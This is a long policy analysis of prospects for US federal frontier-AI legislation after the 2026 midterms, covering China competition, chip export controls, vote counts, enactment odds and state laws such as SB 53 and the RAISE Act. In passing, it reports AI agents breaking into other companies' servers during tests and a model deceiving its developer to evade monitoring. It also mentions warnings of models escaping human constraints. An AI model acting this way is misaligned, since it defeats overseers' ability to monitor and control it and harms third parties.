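The cost is also modest for companies of this size. If frameworks, audits and outside verification cost a developer $50 million a year, which is a deliberately high guess, that would be 1% of the $5 billion in revenue at which the FRONTIER Act's top tier begins. The same cost could ruin a start-up, which is a good reason to require audits only of larger companies, as the bill does.

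A testing law could cause a longer delay. Warner's bill, for example, includes a 45-day review. If an American company had a model ready 93 days before a Chinese competitor could match it, and the review delayed the launch by the full 45 days while the competitor kept to its schedule, the American model would be on the market alone for 48 days instead of 93. Other estimates of the American lead would give different results.

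| Estimate of the lead | Days | Days left after a 45-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out | 64 | 19 |
| Raschka, on 3 December 2026 | 93 | 48 |
| Mozilla, from task lengths | about 134 | about 89 |

A 45-day delay could take half the lead or more. But the added delay would often be shorter, because developers already spend time testing a model between the end of training and its release. If a company would have spent 30 days on its own tests and gives officials access when those tests start, the review adds only 15 days, and the 93-day lead shrinks to 78.

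The delay over several models depends on whether the company keeps working on the next model during each 45-day review. Suppose it normally finishes a model every 120 days and would release three on days 0, 120 and 240. If work continues during the reviews, the releases move to days 45, 165 and 285, so each is 45 days late. If work on the next model had to stop until each review ended, the releases would move to days 45, 210 and 375. The third would be 135 days late, which is enough to eliminate a 93-day lead.

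Delaying an American launch may also slow Chinese developers, because they can train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this. To the extent that Chinese developers depend on distillation, they have to wait for the American model to be released, so a 45-day delay shrinks the American lead by less than 45 days.

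A review before public release also leaves the company free to use the model internally. Internal use is how a model would speed up AI research, so it may matter more for national power than the public release date. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop internal use too. A provisional order followed by a final one would last 135 days, about as long as the entire lead by Mozilla's estimate. But such an order would apply to one company, and its American rivals could carry on.

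Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against requiring disclosure or short reviews that run alongside development. It is a much stronger argument against an approval process with no deadline, because an official could hold back every American model for six months, and a delay that long would erase the American lead on any of these estimates.

### What China requires of its own developers

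China already regulates its AI companies, in some respects more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, interim measures from seven Chinese agencies have governed companies that offer generative AI to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of answers are acceptable. In practice, these requirements work much like government approval before launch.

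However, a large part of this system is censorship. The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the tests mostly cover political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A model could pass them and still help someone attack a power grid. The measures also exempt research and internal use, so a laboratory can build a very capable model without an assessment if it does not offer the model to the public. Complying takes Chinese companies time, but the rules do relatively little about catastrophic risk.

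Chinese officials paid more attention to that risk in November 2026. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

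An essay does not bind Moonshot or Alibaba, and Beijing might publish such warnings to encourage caution abroad while its own companies press ahead. But the party is also warning its own officials about the danger, which counts against the American claim that China will never restrain its developers. We will know more when a draft law appears, particularly if it covers training and internal use, which the 2023 measures leave out.

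### Chip export controls

Rivalry with China has also led to some of the toughest American rules on AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips. The best chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip export rules again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries instead of importing chips, and BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to keep them from getting around the export limits this way. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,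 with an exception for buyers with American headquarters. No frontier safety bill has moved nearly as fast as this rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day it was published (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Congress has tried to go further. In July 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the separate versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said for the first time that he supported adding the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*,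 2026).

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the measures. Banks's act would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. As of early December, Congress had not voted on the final text. In 2025 negotiators dropped an earlier chip proposal from the defence bill at this stage, after Nvidia lobbied against it.

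Opponents of the controls also appeal to American leadership. The former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the chip measures would harm the American AI chip industry. A related worry is that China will build its own chips if it cannot buy American ones. Bessent reported that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, but he thought they were probably many years behind.

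Chip controls are not the kind of federal regulation at issue here, because they don't require American developers to test models or publish safety plans. They do show that both parties will impose heavy costs on one of the most valuable American companies when they think China will lose more. They could also offset delays caused by safety rules. A chip ban that added 45 days to the American lead would make up for the full delay from a review like Warner's.

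### Hawks who want safety rules

Many of the people who worry most about China also want safety rules. Nathaniel Moran, Ted Lieu's Republican partner on the kill-switch bill, sits on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His bill fits the view that the United States should win the race safely. A model that its developer can't shut down endangers the country that built it, and a serious accident could delay American AI by longer than the few weeks needed for testing. The same reasoning favours strong security at the laboratories, because a lead is worth little if China can steal the model weights.

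Hawley, who wants mandatory testing, also introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut AI ties with China. Oliphant (2026) reports in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a long-standing China hawk, joined the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in September 2026 in urging the government to slow the AI arms race. Even Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety. He and Moran largely agree with Trump that the United States should have a lead, but they disagree with him about its purpose.

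Some academics object to describing AI development as a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even when no race exists. If each country expects the other to rush, both have a reason to rush. Developers may then cut corners on safety, tension may turn into conflict, and the winner may gain too much power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing towards superintelligence rather than trying to profit from AI in its economy.

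One objection is that a government can race without announcing it. Some Chinese companies also state their ambitions openly. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was working towards artificial superintelligence, which counts against the claim that China only wants useful applications. These objections weaken the 2018 argument less than the 2025 one, because talk of a race can make developers careless whether or not the race is real. But the 2018 argument gives little guidance to a president who believes that China is already rushing. Such a president would need some reason to think that China would also hold back if the United States did.

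### Talks with Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In Washington they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

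Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Neither government has promised to build less. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. A promise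 to slow down would also be hard to trust unless each side could check what the other was training.

The talks could still make domestic rules more useful. The American government can't warn Beijing about an incident that a company never reported, so the alert channel would work better if the law required companies to report incidents. American officials would also have more to offer in an exchange on testing if they routinely tested every frontier model. Trump has so far pursued the channel without asking Congress to require either reporting or testing.

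### Is China the reason or the excuse?

Competition with China does not seem to be Trump's only reason for opposing AI rules. If it were, he would object to anything that narrowed the American lead, but his administration lets Chinese companies buy the H200 chip, which helps them more directly than an American disclosure law would. The Truthdig opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argued that the administration can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous because it treats American primacy in AI as a matter of national security. On that reading, China is a convenient justification for a policy the administration would prefer anyway.

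But Trump has made the argument repeatedly, even just after agreeing with Xi to cooperate, and he did tighten access to chips in November. He may well believe it and apply it unevenly. His belief matters more than anyone else's because he can veto a bill, and Republican leaders are reluctant to schedule one he opposes. To that extent, competition with China is a real cause of inaction.

The argument seems to have less influence on the members of Congress who write the bills. Cruz has warned about China since at least 2025 but still negotiated over a power to block unsafe models. Obernolte put emergency suspensions into the FRONTIER Act. The parties mainly disagree over preemption, and the failed privacy bill of 2022 suggests they would do so even if China had no AI industry. Leaders who did not want a vote in September 2026 could respectably cite China, but the argument probably did not change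 their minds.

Some people therefore oppose AI regulation because of competition with China, while others use it to justify opposition they hold for other reasons. The mix depends on the proposal. A sincere China hawk has good grounds to oppose a moratorium or an open-ended approval process. Someone who cites China against a duty to publish safety plans and report incidents, which would delay a company by days at most, probably has another objection. The defence bill may soon make that objection harder to hide. If Trump signs a ban on Blackwell sales to China, he will have accepted a large loss for Nvidia to protect the American lead, and it will be difficult to argue that OpenAI can't spare the time to write a report.

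## How likely is a federal law after the 2026 elections?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. From January 2027, Speaker Johnson and Senator Cruz will no longer be able to stop an AI bill by declining to schedule it. But Democrats can't end a filibuster or override a veto by themselves. The chance of a federal law therefore depends on how many Republicans join them and on what President Trump does with the bill.

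### Counting the votes

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, including two independents who sit with them, and Republicans will hold 44. Democrats took nine seats from Republicans (孙, *16年来在参议院最大优势！民主党人未来能做什么？*, 2026). One was in Mississippi, where Scott Colom won after a prolonged count (PBS News, *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi*, 2026). The last was in Alaska, which certified Mary Peltola's win on 23 November. She led by 12,521 votes, far outside the margin for a state-funded recount (Gooding, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, 2026).

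Democrats had at least 259 of the 435 House seats on 2 December and could reach 262, with three races undecided, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). In Minnesota's 1st district, the Republican incumbent trailed by 324 votes and asked for a recount. The other two races are in Louisiana districts that will hold runoffs on 12 December.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans in the chamber |
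|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259–262 | None | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259–262 | 28–31 | 16–18% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

These figures assume that every member votes and that no Democrat defects. The Senate figures are much lower than in the old Congress, when a united Democratic caucus needed 13 Republican senators to end debate and 20 to override a veto. An override would still be harder in the Senate, where Democrats would need a quarter of the Republicans, than in the House, where they would need about a sixth.

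David McCuan, a political scientist quoted by 孙, thought Rand Paul and Lisa Murkowski might make deals with Democrats, as might Ted Cruz, who may want some distance from Trump before a presidential run in 2028. Paul is a poor prospect for an AI bill because he blocked Kennedy's kill-switch bill in September. Kennedy and Josh Hawley are better prospects, and with Murkowski and Cruz they would make exactly four. It would be hard to write a bill that all four would support, because Cruz wants preemption and worries about giving officials too much authority, while Hawley wants officials to test models before release.

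Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Greene quotes the political scientist Gregory Wawro, who doubted that every Democrat would "vote in lockstep". Each Democrat who votes against ending debate raises the number of Republican votes needed by one.

Sarah Binder, who studies the filibuster at the Brookings Institution, expects Republican support to be the harder problem. In Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, she pointed out that few senators sit near the ideological centre. A bill that had moved far enough towards Republicans to win four of them might therefore win a dozen or more. A dozen would bring the total to 68, one more than is needed to override a veto. But some of those Republicans would probably back down if Trump vetoed the bill, because voting for a bill is much easier for them than voting to override the president.

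### What Democrats have proposed since the election

The most detailed plan came from Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, said the Act's safety and transparency requirements had once seemed the best she could get from a Republican Congress, but she now treats them as a minimum. She has to reintroduce the bill anyway, because the old Congress was spending its last weeks on the defence bill and its chip controls.

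Trahan's revised version would give independent evaluators "embedded access" to the largest AI companies, so they could work inside a company without having to rely on its reports. Developers would have to report near misses as well as critical incidents. The government could order a specific correction or pause a model if a developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately. The original bill allowed a suspension only after a licensed verifier had found an imminent catastrophic risk, so the revision appears to let officials step in earlier. Trahan also wants the revision to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

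House Democrats could pass this bill without Republican votes. Obernolte's support would still matter, because a Republican co-author makes it easier for Republican senators to vote for a bill and for Trump to sign it. Each power that Trahan adds to the bill makes Obernolte's support less certain.

AI became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to ask both candidates for a "day-one plan". In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he called for outside evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement and create a select committee on AI. By then, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated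 Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. He also proposed a joint committee with the House (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Neither committee would impose any duty on a company. A new committee could help senators keep up with the technology, but it could also give them a reason to delay legislation until it reports its findings. Schumer's earlier AI roadmap led to no law on frontier AI.

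The Commerce Committee will probably matter more. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace Cruz as chair. In October she published principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cruz may still want preemption of state law in return for his vote, and Cantwell has opposed accepting preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard, so the dispute will continue under a new chair.

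Some Democrats now want much more than testing. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on advanced model development, data centre construction and chip sales to China (Popli, 7 December 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Trump would almost certainly veto a pause. The proposal may make Trahan's bill look moderate by comparison, but it may also persuade some Democrats that the bill is too weak to support.

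AI legislation will also have to compete with other issues for Congress's time. Democrats named the cost of living and ending military action in Iran among their first priorities, according to 孙. The law firm WilmerHale still expected AI to top the agenda in January (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

### Will Trump sign?

Trump has shown little interest in binding rules. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, chose a voluntary accord in September and warned in Shenzhen in November that regulation could hamper innovation. He has said he will veto many of the bills a Democratic Congress sends him, although 孙 reports that he offered to negotiate on subjects such as immigration and health care.

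Relations between Trump and the Democrats may get worse before they negotiate over AI. WilmerHale expects Democrats to use hearings and subpoenas to examine chip exports, military uses of AI and AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom. The White House counsel, William Scharf, warned on 9 November that he would open criminal investigations if House Democrats abused their oversight powers. Hearings could produce evidence that makes a law more popular, but they could also leave Trump unwilling to give Democrats a success.

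The administration takes very powerful AI seriously. It has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and agreed to hold a dialogue with China on the subject. This doesn't tell us much about whether the president would sign a bill regulating frontier AI, because a president who expects superintelligence might want it tested carefully or might want American companies to build it as fast as possible.

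Trump's past decisions suggest he can give way when Congress is nearly united. In 2017 he signed sanctions on Russia that he disliked, after the House passed them 419 to 3 and the Senate 98 to 2. In November 2025 he signed a bill to release the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. He had opposed it for months and changed his position shortly before the House passed it 427 to 1. In both cases a veto would have failed, so he had little to gain from one.

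Trump also vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020 despite its large majorities in Congress, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. This was the only override of his first term, and it came after he had lost an election, on a bill that Congress passes every year. A standalone AI bill in 2027 would have neither advantage.

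Democrats will have some ways to persuade Trump. They can refuse to confirm his nominees, and Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson that the Senate might consider almost none of them over the next two years. They could also confirm some in exchange for his signature on a bill. Democrats will write the first draft of the defence bill in both chambers, which makes negotiators less likely to drop an AI provision from it. If the provision stayed in, Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block it.

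Congress could also write the White House Accord into law. Trump could then describe the bill as making his own agreement permanent, and the six companies that signed it would find it awkward to object. The law would count as federal regulation if it turned their promises into binding disclosure or testing duties. Its value would depend on how much the companies had promised.

The chance of a federal law depends heavily on what the law would do. A duty to publish safety plans and report incidents would cost the largest companies little, and several states already impose one. A power to stop releases could affect the value of companies that much of the stock market depends on. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). A president who worries about another fall would have more reason to veto a power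 to stop releases than a disclosure requirement.

### Voters and campaign money

Trahan argues that voters demanded AI rules in November. She points out that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one. She also cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the AI policy publication Transformer, Hashim (2026) concluded more cautiously that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The technology journalist Casey Newton attributed the Democrats' win mainly to high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, but also saw a backlash against the administration's closeness to large technology companies (Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026)).

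Hashim's reading fits the evidence better. Someone can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills or water use and have no opinion on whether Anthropic should let auditors into its offices. The measures show that many voters will vote against the industry on a local issue, but they are much weaker evidence that a senator would lose a seat by opposing the FRONTIER Act.

In an April 2025 report, the Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project also surveyed people that year, giving them a choice between two policies. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

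The Gallup question is the more useful of the two because it mentions a drawback. But it doesn't mention China, preemption or the power to block a release, all of which opponents of a bill would bring up. Neither question measures how much people care. A senator can safely ignore a view that 80% of voters hold if few of them base their vote on it. Public opinion therefore makes a disclosure law easy to defend, but it probably won't force a reluctant president to sign one.

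Campaign money had seemed a more serious obstacle. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes strict AI rules. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Public First, which Brad Carson helped to found, supports candidates who favour safety rules. Its political arm received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026.

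Hashim reported that groups favouring safety rules "won big" in November, while Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered. He concluded that members of Congress would fear the industry's money less. Newton thought the pro-AI groups and Elon Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections, got almost nothing for their money.

These results are weak evidence of how much the spending affects elections. Republicans lost almost everywhere this year, so the one defeat might have happened with any amount of spending, and the same wave may have helped the safety groups' candidates. Musk also had many aims besides AI policy. But politicians often respond to a group's reputation for winning, and Leading the Future no longer has much of one. Both sides have two years to try again, and the campaign groups are already preparing for the 2028 presidential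 election. A law would be easier to pass in 2027, before most of the money for that election arrives.

### What forecasters expect

The day after the election, Hashim made the boldest forecast, that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected the bill to include mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He reasoned that Democrats would need only four Republican votes in the Senate, that Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat, and that the industry's campaign money now looked less threatening.

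He was less confident that Trump would sign a bill. He thought Trump might blame his advisers for the loss and replace some of them, and AI companies might soften their opposition to avoid angering Congress and a possible Democratic president. In his view, these changes and growing public attention to AI's risks could lead Trump to sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. He forecast that Congress would probably pass a strong bill, and that it would have a better chance than before of becoming law.

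The first few months of 2027 seem early even for passage of an approval law. Late 2027 is more plausible, perhaps as part of the defence bill. An approval law would face a filibuster, two committee chairs with their own ideas and a dispute over preemption. The TAKE IT DOWN Act moved faster, from reintroduction in January 2025 to Trump's signature in May, but nobody objected when the Senate passed it and only two representatives voted against it.

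Several political scientists were more doubtful about legislation of any kind. Casey Burgat of George Washington University told Stevenson that he saw little room for "bipartisan legislating right now" and expected investigations to have the most immediate effect. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute thought that Trump was at about the weakest point of his two terms, and that coalitions large enough to override him had become conceivable. But he expected Democrats to pass some popular bills they knew Trump would veto, to show voters what they would do after 2028.

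These scholars were discussing Congress in general. AI legislation has better prospects than most Democratic priorities, because senior Republicans had already offered federal duties in 2026 and most of the industry wants a national standard. The scholars' doubts should still lower the estimated chance of passing a bill with strong powers, which Democrats might find more useful as a campaign issue than as a compromise.

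In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that heavy regulation would have to get past the veto of a president who prefers a light touch. He saw this as an opportunity for Congress to pass a modest law that deals with the main concerns. Cato would prefer a modest law anyway, so its forecast is also its recommendation, but the reasoning is sound. If Democrats want a law and can't override a veto, they have to write one that Trump will accept.

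Smith and two colleagues, writing for the legal publication Lawfare, expected the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the elections but thought a federal standard was possible. WilmerHale predicted a "dramatic uptick" in legislative activity in the states and in Congress. An uptick is more likely than a new federal law, because Congress can hold hearings and introduce bills without passing any.

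Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Hashim was predicting whether an approval law would pass, while Londono thought something closer to a disclosure law could pass. Prediction markets can mislead in the same way, because a contract on whether Congress will "regulate AI" could pay out on another deepfake law, and one on whether a bill will "pass" could pay out even if Trump later vetoed it.

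### Working out the odds

A bill that Congress passes can become law with the president's consent or over his veto. If *p* is the chance that Congress passes the bill by the end of 2028, *s* the chance that Trump then signs it or lets it take effect unsigned, and *o* the chance that Congress overrides him if he vetoes it, then:

chance of a law = *p* × *s* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *o*

The numbers below are illustrative. The cautious inputs suit someone who agrees with Burgat, and the hopeful ones suit someone whose view is closer to Hashim's.

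| Bill and inputs | Passage (*p*) | Signature (*s*) | Override after a veto (*o*) | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law, cautious | 50% | 30% | 5% | 17% |
| Disclosure law, hopeful | 80% | 60% | 15% | 53% |
| Approval law, cautious | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Approval law, hopeful | 50% | 40% | 10% | 23% |

In the first row, the chance that Congress passes a bill and the president signs it is 50% × 30%, or 15%. The chance that Congress passes a bill and then overrides a veto adds 50% × 70% × 5%, or slightly under 2%. The chances for the two kinds of law can't be added together, because a single bill could contain both sets of duties.

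To see which input matters most, we can start from the cautious figures and raise one input at a time to its hopeful value.

| Input raised to its hopeful value | Disclosure law | Approval law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 3% |
| Passage | 27% | 7% |
| Signature | 31% | 9% |
| Override | 20% | 4% |

Whether Trump signs makes the largest difference to the estimates for both laws, partly because of the ranges chosen. The chances of passage and signature are multiplied together, so the one with the larger proportional uncertainty has more effect. Between the low and high ends of its range, the chance of a signature doubles for a disclosure law and quadruples for an approval law. A wide range seems right for a decision that one unpredictable person will make. Someone who was sure that Trump would sign a modest bill, but doubted that Cantwell and Cruz could ever agree on one, would find that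 passage mattered more.

Inputs between the two extremes seem most reasonable. For a disclosure law, a 70% chance of passage, a 45% chance of signature and a 10% chance that Congress overrides a veto give about a 35% chance of enactment. For an approval law, the corresponding chances of 35%, 20% and 7% give about 9%. An approval law would need much better odds of both passage and signature to become likely. For example, without an override, a 71% chance of each would give it about an even chance of enactment.

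The formula understates the importance of override votes. Trump signed the Russia sanctions and the Epstein bill when he could see that a veto would fail, so those votes mattered even without an override. If Binder is right that a bill able to win four Republican senators might win a dozen, Trump would be more likely to sign any bill that passes the Senate.

Attaching disclosure duties to the defence bill could change the odds in a similar way. Suppose this cut the duties' chance of passing Congress from 70% to 50%, because negotiators might drop them. Suppose it also raised the chance of a signature to 80% and the chance of overriding a veto to 50%, since Congress has overridden Trump on a defence bill before. The duties would then have a 45% chance of becoming law, compared with 35% in a separate bill.

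## What already binds AI companies without a new federal law?

Even if Congress passes nothing before 2029, frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois will require the largest AI companies to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Older laws on deception, negligence and securities fraud also apply to these companies, and companies that sell models in Europe must meet European rules. Most of these laws require a company to disclose what it is doing or pay for harm it has already caused, and very few would let an official stop a release.

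### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the other two.

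The three laws share most of their definitions, almost word for word. California's law defines a frontier developer using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same as the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025). To count as "large", a frontier developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year.

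A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects model weights from theft and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The laws differ more in their deadlines, audits and fines than in these requirements, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show.

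| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
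| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |

The reporting deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model, counts only if someone is injured or killed. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers during a test, as several did in 2026, would probably not trigger a report if it hurt nobody and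 did less than $1 billion of damage.

The main fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue must still publish a basic report on the model and disclose incidents, but the attorney general can't fine it under these provisions if it doesn't.

California and Illinois protect employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a danger to the authorities. Both states also require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats this requirement as an advance on California's law, SB 53. California's protection may be stronger because, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, SB 53 itself lets these employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

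Illinois's main advance is to require an audit. From 2028, a large developer must pay an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed its framework and the law's other transparency rules. As in the FRONTIER Act, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. Nor can the developer make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report. It may redact trade secrets and security details, and need not give state officials an unredacted copy. Like the FRONTIER Act's yearly auditor, the Illinois auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough.

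### How a company's own rules become enforceable

Suppose a company's framework promises that biosecurity experts will test every new model before release. Without these laws, skipping the test would break a voluntary commitment, and the company would mainly risk bad publicity. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and comply with it, and lists failure to comply as a separate violation. California's attorney general could therefore sue over the skipped test and seek up to $1 million, even if the model never harmed anyone. The state would have to prove only that the company promised the test and didn't do it, not that the test was necessary.

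SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard for tests or safeguards, so the company still chooses what to promise. A company that promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" is much harder to sue than one that promises to test every model, so cautious lawyers have a reason to remove firm promises. New York's RAISE Act is slightly better because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The state office that runs the act can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

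The laws also leave a company free to weaken its promises. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, so it could drop the expert test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change the following month. It would struggle to hide the change for long, because its report on the new model must summarise the steps it took under the framework, and all three laws ban materially misleading statements about compliance.

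### The executive order against state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the order's two main tools as Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' federal broadband money. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department was due to flag "onerous" state laws to a new AI Litigation Task Force by 11 March 2026.

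The order could not cancel a state law by itself. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law, but an executive order gives the president no new powers, and Congress has given him no general power to set aside state AI laws. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only if a statute authorizes it. The Justice Department therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The president's power to withhold broadband money also depends on the conditions Congress set.

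The order did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois adopted a stricter law the following summer. New York did cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the cut as a move towards California's law, which the order also threatened.

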